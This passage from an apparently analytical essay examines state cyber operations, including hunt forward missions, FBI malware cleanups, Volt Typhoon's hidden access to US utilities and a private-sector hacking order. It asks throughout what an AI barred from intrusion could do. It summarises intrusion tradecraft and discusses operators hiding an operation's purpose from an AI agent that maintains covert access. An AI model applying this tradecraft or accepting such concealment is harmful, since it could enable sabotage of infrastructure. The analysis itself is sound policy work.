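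A team is also limited to protecting the networks that its host opens to it. About an hour before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers attacked a satellite network run by Viasat, an American company, and disabled tens of thousands of modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. Ukraine's other systems held up better than many observers had expected. But Ukrainian staff had been dealing with Russian attacks since at least 2015, and Microsoft and other companies were helping them, so the American team's contribution is impossible to isolate.

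The mission also helped defenders elsewhere. In July 2022, Cyber Command and Ukraine's security service published 20 previously unknown technical markers of malware from Ukrainian networks, which other defenders could search for in their own networks.

An AI barred from intrusion could have helped with every stage of this work, but it would have needed to know exactly which networks Ukraine had opened. An intruder's trail often leads from one network into another, and the next server might belong to a company in Warsaw that had not given anyone access.

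### How many missions, and for whom

The Cyber National Mission Force deployed on about five of these missions in 2018 and expected to complete about 25 in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year* (2024). FedScoop reported a total of 27 deployments to 15 countries as of March 2022. In April 2026, Rudd told senators that the force had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries.

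Publicly named hosts include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Canada and Zambia. C4ISRNET's *Secretive US cyber force deployed 22 times to aid foreign governments* adds Ukraine. Some governments ask for help only after an attack. Albania did so after hackers it linked to Iran disrupted its public services in 2022, and U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber National Mission Force* lists the resulting search as the first there.

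Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reported that Rudd expected the command's total for all kinds of missions to rise further in 2026. But the command has not explained what it counts as a mission, and a single hunt can take a team months and cover several networks. The share of forward defence that depends on a partner's consent is therefore unknown.

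Britain has adopted a similar practice. Major General Mike Fayers, who commands its Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, said in November 2026 that his personnel were travelling to countries in Europe and Asia to look for hackers preparing attacks on British military systems. ITPro's *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals* reported that they go only where the host country agrees. Fayers described the change as "defending ourselves forward of our own networks".

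Consent gives American teams access only to partners' networks. Russia will not invite them to search the servers from which its intelligence services launch attacks. A hunt forward team can find a Russian tool once it has reached a victim, but usually can't see what Russian operators are still building. A team that searches a ministry's network for Russians can also learn a great deal about the ministry, so governments that worry about American spying may not want the help.

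### Deleting Islamic State files on allies' servers

An ally that would welcome a hunt forward team may still object when Cyber Command acts on its territory without asking. This happened with Operation Glowing Symphony, a campaign against the Islamic State's propaganda that began in November 2016. American operators used stolen passwords to enter the group's administrator accounts, changed the passwords to lock the administrators out, and deleted videos and other files. NPR interviewed members of the task force in 2019 and reported that they had got in partly through phishing emails and had found that most of the group's media passed through ten accounts and servers.

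Much of this material was on commercial servers outside Iraq and Syria, in countries where the United States was not fighting. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that officials had argued for weeks about whether to tell those countries before acting. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to notify them because the agencies relied on those governments for intelligence and arrests and feared losing their cooperation. Pentagon officials worried about leaks and did not think that deleting the group's files required notice. The administration notified about 15 countries but acted in only five or six.

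Giving a partner notice is weaker than getting its consent. Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict then at Stanford University, wrote in a 2019 Lawfare article, *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, that some of the servers involved in the operation were in Germany. He said the German government received some kind of notice but no request for its agreement, which caused much frustration.

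Smeets expected defend forward to cause more such disputes, since hackers routinely work through computers in allied countries. He thought allies who discovered American operators in their networks would trust Washington less, and that the operations could disrupt the allies' own intelligence work. If a German agency is secretly watching a server to learn who uses it, and Cyber Command wipes that server, the agency loses its source. An adversary that notices these disputes could route its attacks through the ally most likely to object.

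The risk to intelligence work seems the hardest to dismiss, because an apology can restore some trust but not a lost source. There is little public evidence of how often sources are lost this way. Smeets suggested that allies agree in advance, through memoranda of understanding, on when one may operate in networks on another's territory. That would address much of the complaint about sovereignty, but the hosting company, which owns the server, would not have consented and may not know about the agreement.

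The case for skipping the allies' consent is that one slow or unwilling government could shelter an attacker. That risk would matter a great deal if a ransomware attack were hours away. It mattered less for propaganda that had circulated for years, and the United States could have asked many of the hosting companies or local police forces to remove it. The operation's benefits are also disputed. Task force members told NPR that the group's media operation had shrunk drastically within six months, while officials told the Post that much of the material had reappeared or moved to new servers. The Islamic State was losing territory at the same time, which makes the operation's effect harder to measure.

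An AI that refused intrusion would have declined at the phishing stage. Notifying 15 governments would not have changed that.

### What a search warrant allows

Inside the United States, the FBI gets its authority to search computers remotely from judges. Until December 2016, the federal rule on search warrants, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, generally allowed a magistrate judge to authorise searches only in the judge's own district. There are 94 districts, and a botnet can have victims in all of them. Since an amendment that month, a single judge can authorise remote searches across districts if criminals have used technology to hide where a computer is, or if investigators are looking into damage to computers in five or more districts. Agents still have to show probable cause and make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they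 searched.

The FBI can clean thousands of machines remotely because the malware on them already accepts remote commands. Investigators analyze a sample of the malware to learn the format of those commands and whether one of them will remove it. They test that command on the same models of device, compile a list of infected addresses in the United States, and submit both the command and the list to a judge. After the judge signs, they send the command and record the replies.

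In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, and left behind web shells, which are small scripts that let somebody control a server over the internet. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained, perhaps because each had its own file name and location. According to the Justice Department (2021), agents copied each remaining shell belonging to one hacking group, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell.

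PlugX, malware used by Chinese state-backed hackers, had spread so widely that many copies were still contacting an internet address its operators had stopped using. Sekoia.io, a French security company, took over that address in 2023 for about seven dollars and then discovered that whoever controlled it could command the malware to delete itself. The FBI tested the commands with French partners and, according to the Justice Department, obtained nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to use them on American computers.

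Routers are harder to protect, because an outdated router remains open to attack after the malware is removed. In December 2023 agents removed malware from routers in the KV botnet, which the Chinese group Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its intrusions. They also blocked the routers' communication with the devices that controlled the botnet, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

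The FBI led another router operation, called Masquerade, in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had stolen passwords for thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide and changed a setting that controls where a router looks up website addresses. The Russians could then send chosen targets to a fake copy of a page such as their email login and collect their passwords. The Justice Department announced that FBI commands had collected evidence, restored the setting and closed the route the hackers had used to get in.

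| Operation | American machines changed | What the cleanup left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells, April 2021 | Hundreds of servers | The servers still needed patching, and other malware could remain on them |
| KV botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | A restart removed the protection against reinfection |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Owners still needed antivirus software and updates to prevent reinfection |
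| Operation Masquerade, April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states, with no total announced | A factory reset reversed the changes |

The Justice Department reported that the PlugX and router commands did not interfere with normal use or collect the contents of people's communications. This is the government's assessment of its own work, although MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped with the testing for Masquerade.

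All four operations changed machines without their owners' consent, so an AI barred from intrusion would have refused to send the commands. It could still have analysed the malware, tested the commands on the FBI's own equipment and drafted the notices to owners. For the AI to send the commands as well, its supplier would have to write an exception for court orders and give it a reliable way to check that an order was genuine and covered the target machine.

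### What the owners learned

Owners generally heard about the cleanup afterwards. In the Exchange case, the FBI sent emails from an official address to owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the others. It also used providers to notify owners in the PlugX and Masquerade cases. Security training often recommends ignoring unexpected emails like these, so an owner who does might never find out about the cleanup.

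The delay was partly deliberate. The FBI did not warn owners before it deleted PlugX because the hackers might have learned of the plan and adjusted their malware, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The first PlugX warrant dated from August 2024, but The Record reported that the Justice Department was able to put off public disclosure until January 2025. Five months of secrecy is harder to justify than a few weeks, though the operation was still in progress for most of that time.

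The concern about interference was reasonable. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the operators of a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices in the United States and elsewhere tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting it in 2024.

### Whether the infections came back

No agency has published the share of cleaned machines that hackers infected again within, say, six months, which would settle whether cleaning has a lasting effect. The available evidence suggests that cleaning a machine works for a time and that the hackers then look for other machines.

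The KV botnet's operators tried to recover it almost at once. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, saw them try to exploit about 3,000 routers over three days in December 2023. That attempt did not restore the botnet to its earlier state, partly because Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' servers. But in November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding it from similar ageing Cisco and NetGear routers. The Justice Department had warned that this could happen, since the manufacturers no longer issued security updates for most of the affected models. The lasting remedy was for owners to buy new routers, which a warrant cannot require.

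Russian military intelligence behaved in much the same way, and kept hijacking routers after the Justice Department cleaned hundreds used by Unit 26165 in January 2024. Masquerade targeted the same unit two years later. By then the unit was using TP-Link routers rather than the Ubiquiti models in the earlier network, so the routers cleaned in 2024 may have stayed clean.

Uren (2026) drew a similar conclusion about Beijing in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*. He expected it to keep using botnets because they are too useful to give up, but he still favours disrupting them. The cleanups look worthwhile if the goal is to protect particular owners and make hackers spend time on replacements. There is much less support for the claim that they change a hostile state's decisions.

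### The owner who never agreed, and the machine abroad

Critics of these operations are right that a warrant is not consent, since it lets the state act whether or not the owner agrees. Police use warrants to search suspects' homes, but in these operations the FBI changes property that belongs to victims, many of whom would have agreed if asked.

The FBI asked computer owners for consent in 2011, when it acted against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. A court order let the government replace the command servers and send the malware a command to stop running, but agents sought written consent before removing it. About two dozen organisations agreed, which was enough to clean some 19,000 computers. Asking worked because a few large organisations owned so many of the machines. It would work badly for thousands of households that don't know they have a problem, and each request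 could alert the hackers.

A warrant provides some of the protection that consent would. An independent judge reviews the FBI's plan, and the warrant limits which machines agents may enter, what they may do there, and for how long. But the judge hears only from the government and may struggle to assess the code. Rule 41 also arguably covers searches and seizures but not repairs. Deleting a web shell after copying it resembles a seizure, but changing a router's settings to keep hackers out is harder to call one. Owners have little reason to sue over a harmless repair, so courts have had few chances to decide the question.

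An American warrant also gives no authority over a computer in another country. This is a serious limit, since PlugX has turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*. Sekoia offered each country's authorities the means to clean the machines on their own territory. It later reported that 34 countries had asked for its data and that it had carried out deletions for ten of them under each country's own law. This was slow and left machines in most countries uncleaned, but no state had to enter another's territory without permission.

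Two more operations in 2026 relied on the same kind of cooperation. In one, in June, police from several countries removed malware called SocGholish from 14,971 hacked websites, the Shadowserver Foundation reported. The RCMP (2026), Canada's federal police, listed the United States, Britain, France and Germany among the participating countries. Dutch police cleaned the sites and notified their owners, partly through public services that tell people about stolen passwords, according to Cyber Security News. If some of the sites were on servers in countries that had not taken part, cleaning them raised the same sovereignty question as an American operation would.

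In November the FBI and its foreign partners removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Criminals used the malware to gain access to victims' systems, then sold that access to ransomware gangs. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) linked Gootloader to attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million.

Authorities sometimes disrupt a botnet without cleaning the victims' machines. In March 2026 American officials used court orders against the servers controlling four large botnets, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. When they disrupted two Chinese espionage systems around the start of September, Uren explains, they could seize internet domains because the hackers had written fixed domain names into their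 software. Seizing a domain is much less intrusive than sending commands to thousands of homes, but it works only if the malware depends on a name or server that a cooperative court can reach.

None of these methods gives the United States lawful access to a server that a Russian or Chinese agency runs at home, because no friendly government can invite a team to search it and no local judge will sign a warrant. Most of the hacked routers that hide an attacker's location from American defenders are in cooperative countries, where permission to access machines used in an attack is often obtainable. Where a state can't get permission, it has to either break into the machines or defend itself without doing so.

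### The FBI's September 2026 strategy

The FBI wants to do more of this work. It published its first public *Cyber Strategy* on 9 September 2026. Brett Leatherman, who leads its Cyber Division, said he wanted to replace the "ad-hoc way" in which it conducts disruptions with a steadier practice, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Since the start of 2025, the bureau had carried out 50 "sequenced operations", campaigns in which agencies and companies act in a planned order, according to The Record's *FBI releases first public cybersecurity strategy*. That total is not a count of intrusions, because it includes a joint effort with Microsoft against the Lumma malware's infrastructure as well as the router cleanup.

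In the strategy, the FBI promises to pursue "the actor, not the victim", to use the least intrusive investigative method feasible and to notify the targets it identifies. It also plans to expand its Computer Network Operations programme, which gives investigators tools to collect information remotely, conduct surveillance and disrupt hackers when traditional methods won't work. Those tools are for operations that are "court-authorized or otherwise lawfully authorized". The words "otherwise lawfully authorized" could allow operations without a warrant, perhaps under the bureau's counterintelligence powers. The FBI does not specify which operations these would be, and anyone who supplied it with an AI on the understanding that a judge reviews every intrusion would want to know.

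Most of the AI uses that the FBI lists involve no intrusion. It wants AI to sort large sets of data, analyse malware, map hackers' infrastructure and decide which victims to notify first. The law firm Mayer Brown advised companies to consider that data they share after an attack may pass through these systems (Mondaq, 2026). Whether victims consent to this use of their data is a separate question from whether they consent to someone entering their machines.

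The bureau also intends to adopt AI agents quickly to "securely scale defense and disruption", and Leatherman said it would use AI in both defensive and offensive operations, MeriTalk reported. The strategy keeps AI-assisted work under human review and legal controls, but does not specify whether a person must approve each command before an agent sends it to a router, or only the operation as a whole.

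## Hidden access to power grids, Chinese and American

Volt Typhoon, which American agencies identify as a Chinese state hacking group, used the routers that the FBI cleaned in the KV botnet operation to hide its route into the networks of American power, water and transport companies. It stayed in some of those networks for years without breaking anything, and American officials concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a war. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had hidden code in Russia's electricity grid. A state can use such access equally well for defence or attack, and may not have decided which.

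### What Volt Typhoon did in American utilities

The most detailed official account is a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the NSA and the FBI after the three agencies had investigated the break-ins. Most of the affected organisations were in communications, energy, transport and water, on the mainland and in territories including Guam, where the American military has major bases. In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

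Volt Typhoon usually followed the same steps. It studied an organisation's network and staff, then got in through a flaw in internet-connected equipment, such as a firewall. Next it looked for an administrator's password, which let it reach the domain controller, the server that checks every employee's login. There it copied the database of user names and scrambled passwords, and probably unscrambled the passwords later on its own computers. From then on it could log in as an ordinary employee. It rarely installed malware and relied mostly on commands built into Windows. This method, called "living off the land", is hard to detect because the organisation's own administrators use the same commands every day.

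Utilities run their offices on one set of computers and their pumps, valves and circuit breakers on another, called operational technology. Volt Typhoon broke into the office computers and often looked for a way from there into the operational technology. In one confirmed case it reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second. The agencies warned that hackers with this access could disrupt energy and water controls, or tamper with the air conditioning that cools server rooms.

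### Why the agencies ruled out ordinary spying

CISA and its partners had "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves to disrupt services. They thought the choice of targets did not fit espionage. Some victims were small organisations that served larger ones or important locations, and a small water company, for example, holds little secret information that a foreign government would want.

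The hackers' behaviour supported the same conclusion. Spies usually copy documents and keep coming back for more, but these hackers went quiet after stealing passwords and returned mainly to steal newer ones, which kept their access working but produced little intelligence. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another they copied the database twice in nine months.

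The government became confident after months of further investigation. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that when Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, the company had only medium confidence that the hackers wanted the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

The hackers sometimes took more than passwords. They spent about ten months in the systems of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts until the utility noticed them shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. Dragos, the industrial security company that helped remove them, found that they were collecting data on the utility's operational technology. A Dragos expert quoted in WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* said they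 were seeking operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

That weakens one of the agencies' reasons but supports their conclusion. A foreign government has little use for a small town's grid layout unless it is thinking about how to disrupt the grid. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* takes a similar view, that the hackers wanted information for planning later attacks and did not intend to cause an immediate blackout.

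### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China publicly denies involvement. Its officials had usually blamed a criminal group for the intrusions, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's anonymous sources said that at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials instead linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. They concluded that China wanted to scare the United States out of getting involved in a conflict over Taiwan, SecurityWeek reported.

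This evidence is thin because it depends on how the Americans understood an ambiguous remark. If they understood it correctly, Beijing may see the access as a deterrent. But a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, and Volt Typhoon took great care to stay hidden. That secrecy fits preparation for an attack better than a warning, although China could have decided to use the access as a warning once the Americans found it.

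### Volt Typhoon in 2026

The campaign continues. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told a Senate subcommittee in January 2026 that his people had seen Chinese hackers in telecommunications and critical infrastructure. "We execute operations to get them out of those networks", he said, according to The Watch's *U.S. launches counter cyber defense initiative to deter CCP infiltration* (2026). But The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reported that Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said the following month that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thinks the largest electricity companies can find and remove the hackers, but many water utilities never will. His company sells the services such utilities would need, so he has an interest in the warning, but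 American officials also think any count of the victims is probably too low.

In late October, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, which had earlier tracked the KV botnet, described a second network that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its most sensitive intrusions. They call it Silent Train. Volt Typhoon started building it before the FBI's cleanup of the KV botnet in December 2023 and used it more heavily afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). For each session, the operators link several hacked devices into a chain. They then take the chain apart and restore many of the routers to their original state, which leaves no permanent network and much less for the FBI to clean.

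Through these chains the group attacked the systems that large organisations use to manage their networks, sometimes through flaws the software makers did not yet know about. A hacker who controls a management system can reach many machines without breaking into each one. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had used Silent Train to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited anonymous sources who said the activity had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

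None of these accounts attributes a power cut or a water failure to Volt Typhoon, but hackers backed by Iran have caused both kinds of damage this year, according to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026). In July, at least 12 American states reported attacks on water utilities. Some operators lost control of equipment, and water pressure fell. The paper also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days.

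### The reported American code in Russia's grid

On 15 June 2019 The New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the United States was stepping up its intrusions into Russia's electricity grid. American operators had probed the grid since at least 2012 and had now placed code inside it and other targets, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*. There was no evidence that they had cut off any power. The reported purpose was partly to warn Russia and partly to be ready for cyberattacks if a major conflict broke out (Sullivan, 2019, *New York Times*). Two administration officials told the Times they believed President Trump had not received a detailed briefing about the code.

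The official responses didn't settle whether the report was true. Trump called it "a virtual act of treason" and also said it was false, but these claims conflict because a made-up story would not reveal a secret. The Times replied that officials had known about the story in advance and raised no safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US 'treason'* (2019). According to Reuters' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019), an unnamed security source in Moscow told state news agencies that Russia had discovered and stopped American attempts to attack the control systems of its infrastructure. Russia had its own reasons to present the Americans as aggressive and unsuccessful.

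No American official has confirmed the operation on the record, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for Volt Typhoon, on which government investigators published technical details. But officials did not object to the story, which suggests that some were content for Russia to read it. GZERO Media (2019) thought the leak was probably intentional and compared the operation to mining a harbour.

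If the report is accurate, the operation fits poorly with the reasoning behind defend forward. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, asked whether it was persistent engagement or preparation for a battle. Persistence theorists have little confidence in threats of later punishment, and code that could black out a Russian city does not take away Russian hackers' tools. Such code is useful as a threat or as a weapon, and American officials think Volt Typhoon's access is for the same purposes.

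Neither intrusion was aggression under resolution 3314, because neither involved armed force. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force, so Russia might argue that deliberately leaking the story was unlawful even if placing the code was not. On the French view of sovereignty, both intrusions were unlawful as soon as the hackers got in.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Political scientists have studied a broader version of this problem, called the security dilemma, since the 1950s. A state takes steps to protect itself, those steps frighten its neighbours, and the neighbours respond in ways that leave everyone less safe. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, an essay summarising his 2017 book of the same name, Buchanan argues that computer networks make the problem worse.

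Buchanan's argument starts with the preparation a cyberattack requires. An army can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but a cyber weapon that does precise damage usually has to fit a particular system. The attacker needs to get into that system, learn how it works, and perhaps test the code on a copy. This takes a long time, and the result is hard to use against a different target. A state that wants the option of switching off a rival's grid in a crisis must therefore break in long beforehand, even if it only wants a deterrent or a contingency plan. According to Ohio State University's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan's examples include a broad American plan for cyberattacks on Iran.

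States also break into networks for defence. Citing documents leaked by Snowden, Buchanan describes how the NSA got into computers that Chinese hackers were using. It learned who the hackers were, which tools they used, whom they had attacked and whom they planned to attack next. As a review in Lawfare points out, a state can watch an army from a satellite without crossing a border, but it often has to enter a network to see an attack being prepared there.

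But these purposes need much the same access. Buchanan notes that the attacks that erased computers at Sony and at the Saudi oil company Aramco required no more access than a defensive intrusion would. A team that enters a network to watch for attacks could therefore wipe it if given new orders. Intentions also "can change overnight", according to a review by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

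When the target finds the intruder, it can't tell why the intruder broke in. Its leaders may decide that an attack is coming and strike first, or break into the intruder's networks to find out more. The intruder may take that as a threat in turn. Defense One (2017) described how American implants in Russian systems could lead Russia to take "defensive" measures that threatened the United States. On this account, two states could come close to war even though neither wanted to harm the other.

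Buchanan allows that leaders might judge an intrusion to be routine contingency planning and ignore it, though some summaries of his argument have states always assuming the worst. The leaders' judgment depends on how much they trust the other state, how important the network is, and how much they fear intrusions in general. Trust is low between the United States and China or Russia, and a power grid is about as important as a network can be, so leaders are likely to assume the worst about an intrusion there.

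Washington interpreted Volt Typhoon as preparation to disrupt American utilities, but its known response was restrained. It published warnings, cleaned routers and removed the hackers where it could find them. On the available evidence, the intrusion led to suspicion and more cyber operations rather than an armed response, though this one case doesn't settle whether intrusions generally lead to escalation. Washington may also have been right about China's intentions, in which case there was no misunderstanding.

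### Signs that separate spying from preparation

A defender can look for clues to an intruder's purpose in its choice of targets, the tools it leaves behind and the data it takes. The American agencies based their judgement of Volt Typhoon on its choice of targets and its pattern of behaviour.

The choice of target is probably the best guide to whether a hacker plans spying or sabotage. Water pumps hold no secrets, so a hacker who spends years in networks close to them is probably interested in stopping them. But many networks are useful for both purposes. A hacker inside a telephone company, for example, could listen to calls or block them. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reported that American officials consider Volt Typhoon's targets useful for gathering intelligence as well as for cutting off power or ports.

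The October findings are more ambiguous on this point than the 2024 advisory. Most of the Silent Train targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, which any intelligence service would want to spy on, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports. The researchers still suspected preparation for disruption because the group concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, a pattern they linked to networks serving the Indo-Pacific. Their inference is reasonable, but those states also have many defence organisations to spy on. The researchers cautioned that they had not seen all of the group's activity.

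Malware written to open circuit breakers, such as the program that cut power in part of Kyiv in 2016, is strong evidence of preparation for sabotage because it has no other use. Volt Typhoon mostly left no such malware, because it used Windows commands and stolen passwords. Its access could still be dangerous, since someone with an administrator's password may be able to shut down a system through its normal controls. If American operators did place potentially crippling code in Russia's grid, as the Times reported, that code is a clearer sign of hostile preparation than most of what the agencies have described in Volt Typhoon's case.

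The type of data matters more than whether the hackers took any. Stolen blueprints for a fighter aircraft help a rival build one, while a utility's operating procedures are mostly useful for running or sabotaging the utility. Dragos found that throughout 2025 Volt Typhoon was also stealing sensor readings and interacting directly with devices connected to operational technology, which strengthens the case that it was preparing for disruption. Specialists still use different labels. Bamber and Shelley call Volt Typhoon an espionage campaign that analysts believe was preparing for disruption, and their database lists data theft as one of the incident types. In April 2026, CISA and its foreign partners warned about hacked devices used by Volt Typhoon and another Chinese group. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) described networks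 used to spy and steal data.

Together, these signs can separate ordinary spying from preparation for an attack fairly well if investigators have many victims to compare. A small utility that found a stranger using an employee's password would have much less evidence. No technical sign shows whether a state intends to launch the attack it has prepared or hopes never to use it, because both require the same access to the same controls. The Iranian attacks on water utilities left no such doubt, but only because they had already caused damage.

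The signs are also of limited help to a state whose own spies have been discovered. Suppose the NSA enters a Chinese military hacking unit's network solely to get early warning of attacks. It would be inside an important military system, using stolen passwords and copying operational data, so China would have good reason to suspect that the NSA was preparing an attack.

### Cyber Command in Venezuela and Iran

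China and Russia also have to consider Cyber Command's other operations. In 2026 the command publicly acknowledged supporting Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured Maduro, and Epic Fury, the operation against Iran. Rudd wrote in his April statement to senators that his staff had contributed "cyber effects and intelligence" to the raid. Nextgov reported that he also told a House committee that the command's roles in both operations were "prime examples" of integrating cyber operations with the rest of the military. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already acknowledged the command's role in the Maduro raid and in operations against Iran's nuclear facilities.

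These statements confirm that the command took part, and that in Venezuela it did more than collect information, but they do not identify the systems it affected. The claim that a cyberattack caused the power cuts in Caracas remains disputed, and Rudd did not confirm it. On Iran, his written statement is more specific about defence than attack, and describes helping Israel and other regional partners strengthen their networks.

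In the same statement, Rudd described defending forward, including hunt forward missions and work to stop Chinese hackers from pre-positioning in American infrastructure. His command therefore tries to remove hidden access that China might use in a war while also supplying cyber effects for American military operations. Armed forces normally both defend and attack, but another government that found Cyber Command in its networks could not safely assume that the intruders were there only to watch for hackers.

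The command's Cyber National Mission Force defends the country against foreign hackers, while separate headquarters run by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines support commanders in particular regions. A company that wanted its AI used only for defence might try to supply the first group alone. But the separation is incomplete. All of these units answer to Rudd, who described staff "pivoting" to the Venezuela mission. MeriTalk reported that Hartman also stressed that the command should quickly pass lessons from offensive operations to defensive teams. Defensive teams can also pass information to offensive ones. There is no public evidence on whether any access used in Venezuela or Iran began as a defensive intrusion.

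Absolute Resolve also comes much closer to the legal definition of aggression than the earlier cyber operations do, as far as is known. Resolution 3314 lists an attack by one state's armed forces on another's territory as an example of aggression. The administration presented the raid as support for an arrest, and an AI asked to help with the cyber part would have had to either judge that claim or ignore it. If the AI was asked only to keep a Venezuelan server accessible, it might not have known that aggression was in question.

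### An AI asked only to keep access open

Keeping access open is mostly routine work. Somebody has to log in occasionally to check that a stolen password still works, copy the new passwords after employees change them, and delete the records of the visit. Volt Typhoon's operators often typed their commands by hand. An AI agent could do this work in many more networks at once, and Cyber Command already uses AI for related tasks. Rudd listed "exploitation" and "maneuver" among the capabilities the command is improving with AI. In American military doctrine, exploitation in cyberspace includes both collecting intelligence and preparing for future operations, and it can be part of an offensive or a defensive mission.

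An AI agent that renews access to a foreign network every month may be helping its operators watch for attacks, hold a deterrent in reserve or prepare to destroy something, and its commands could be the same in each case. Unlike the target, the agent may see the operators' instructions. But military and intelligence organisations limit what each person knows about an operation, and they could limit what an AI knows in the same way. Lee described this kind of division on the Chinese side, where a group that Dragos calls Sylvanite breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon for further use. An AI doing Sylvanite's job would not need to know how the access would be used.

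The agent could ask what the access is for, and the operator might honestly answer that it is for early warning. But that answer describes only the present plan. A year later, during a crisis, a commander who has never dealt with the agent could use the same access to cut off the power. The agent would then have helped make the attack possible, even though the operator had answered honestly.

An AI agent can judge an operation partly by its target. Documents and software often reveal that a network belongs to a power company, and a state that wants warning of cyberattacks will usually learn more from the hackers' own computers than from a power station. The agent could therefore treat hidden access to a power station's controls as probable preparation for disruption, whatever its operator told it. This rule would have covered the reported American operation in Russia. It works less well for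 the management systems that Volt Typhoon reached through Silent Train, because one such system may control connections for a bank, a hospital and an air base, and the agent may see only the management software.

If the agent refuses to keep renewing the passwords, the state may lose its access before anyone knows whether the refusal was justified, and may need months to get back in. Until then, it loses both the early warning and the ability to attack that the access provided. If the agent complies, the state keeps both, and somebody else chooses how to use them.

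If the agent refused only destructive acts, its refusal would come too late to prevent this. It could spend three years maintaining access to a power company and then decline an order to shut the company down, but the operator would already have a working password that a person or a simple script could use to carry out the order.

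## The August 2026 order letting private firms enter foreign networks

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice and Homeland Security departments to set up a programme in which private American companies break into foreign criminals' networks on the government's behalf. Companies had long helped disrupt botnets, but mostly by analysing malware and going to court, as Microsoft did against TrickBot. A company that entered a criminal's server without permission risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

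NSPM-13, which governs military cyber operations, is secret, but the White House published the August order, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), except for a classified annex. The public text shows how the government tried to write limits on intrusion, and the supplier of a constrained AI has to do much the same.

Officials had earlier described a more modest role for companies. The March 2026 national strategy promised incentives for companies to disrupt adversaries' networks, but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, soon said he did not mean companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported. The August programme fits that statement only if a campaign that companies carry out under federal direction counts as the government's own.

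### From a victim's report to an approved operation

Only private US companies may take part. Each must sign a contract with one of the two departments and meet standards for technical skill, past performance in cyber operations, secure premises and staff vetting. Officials will review each company at least once a year. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, forfeited if the company breaks the contract. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect most participants to be defence and intelligence contractors or small firms that specialise in offensive hacking.

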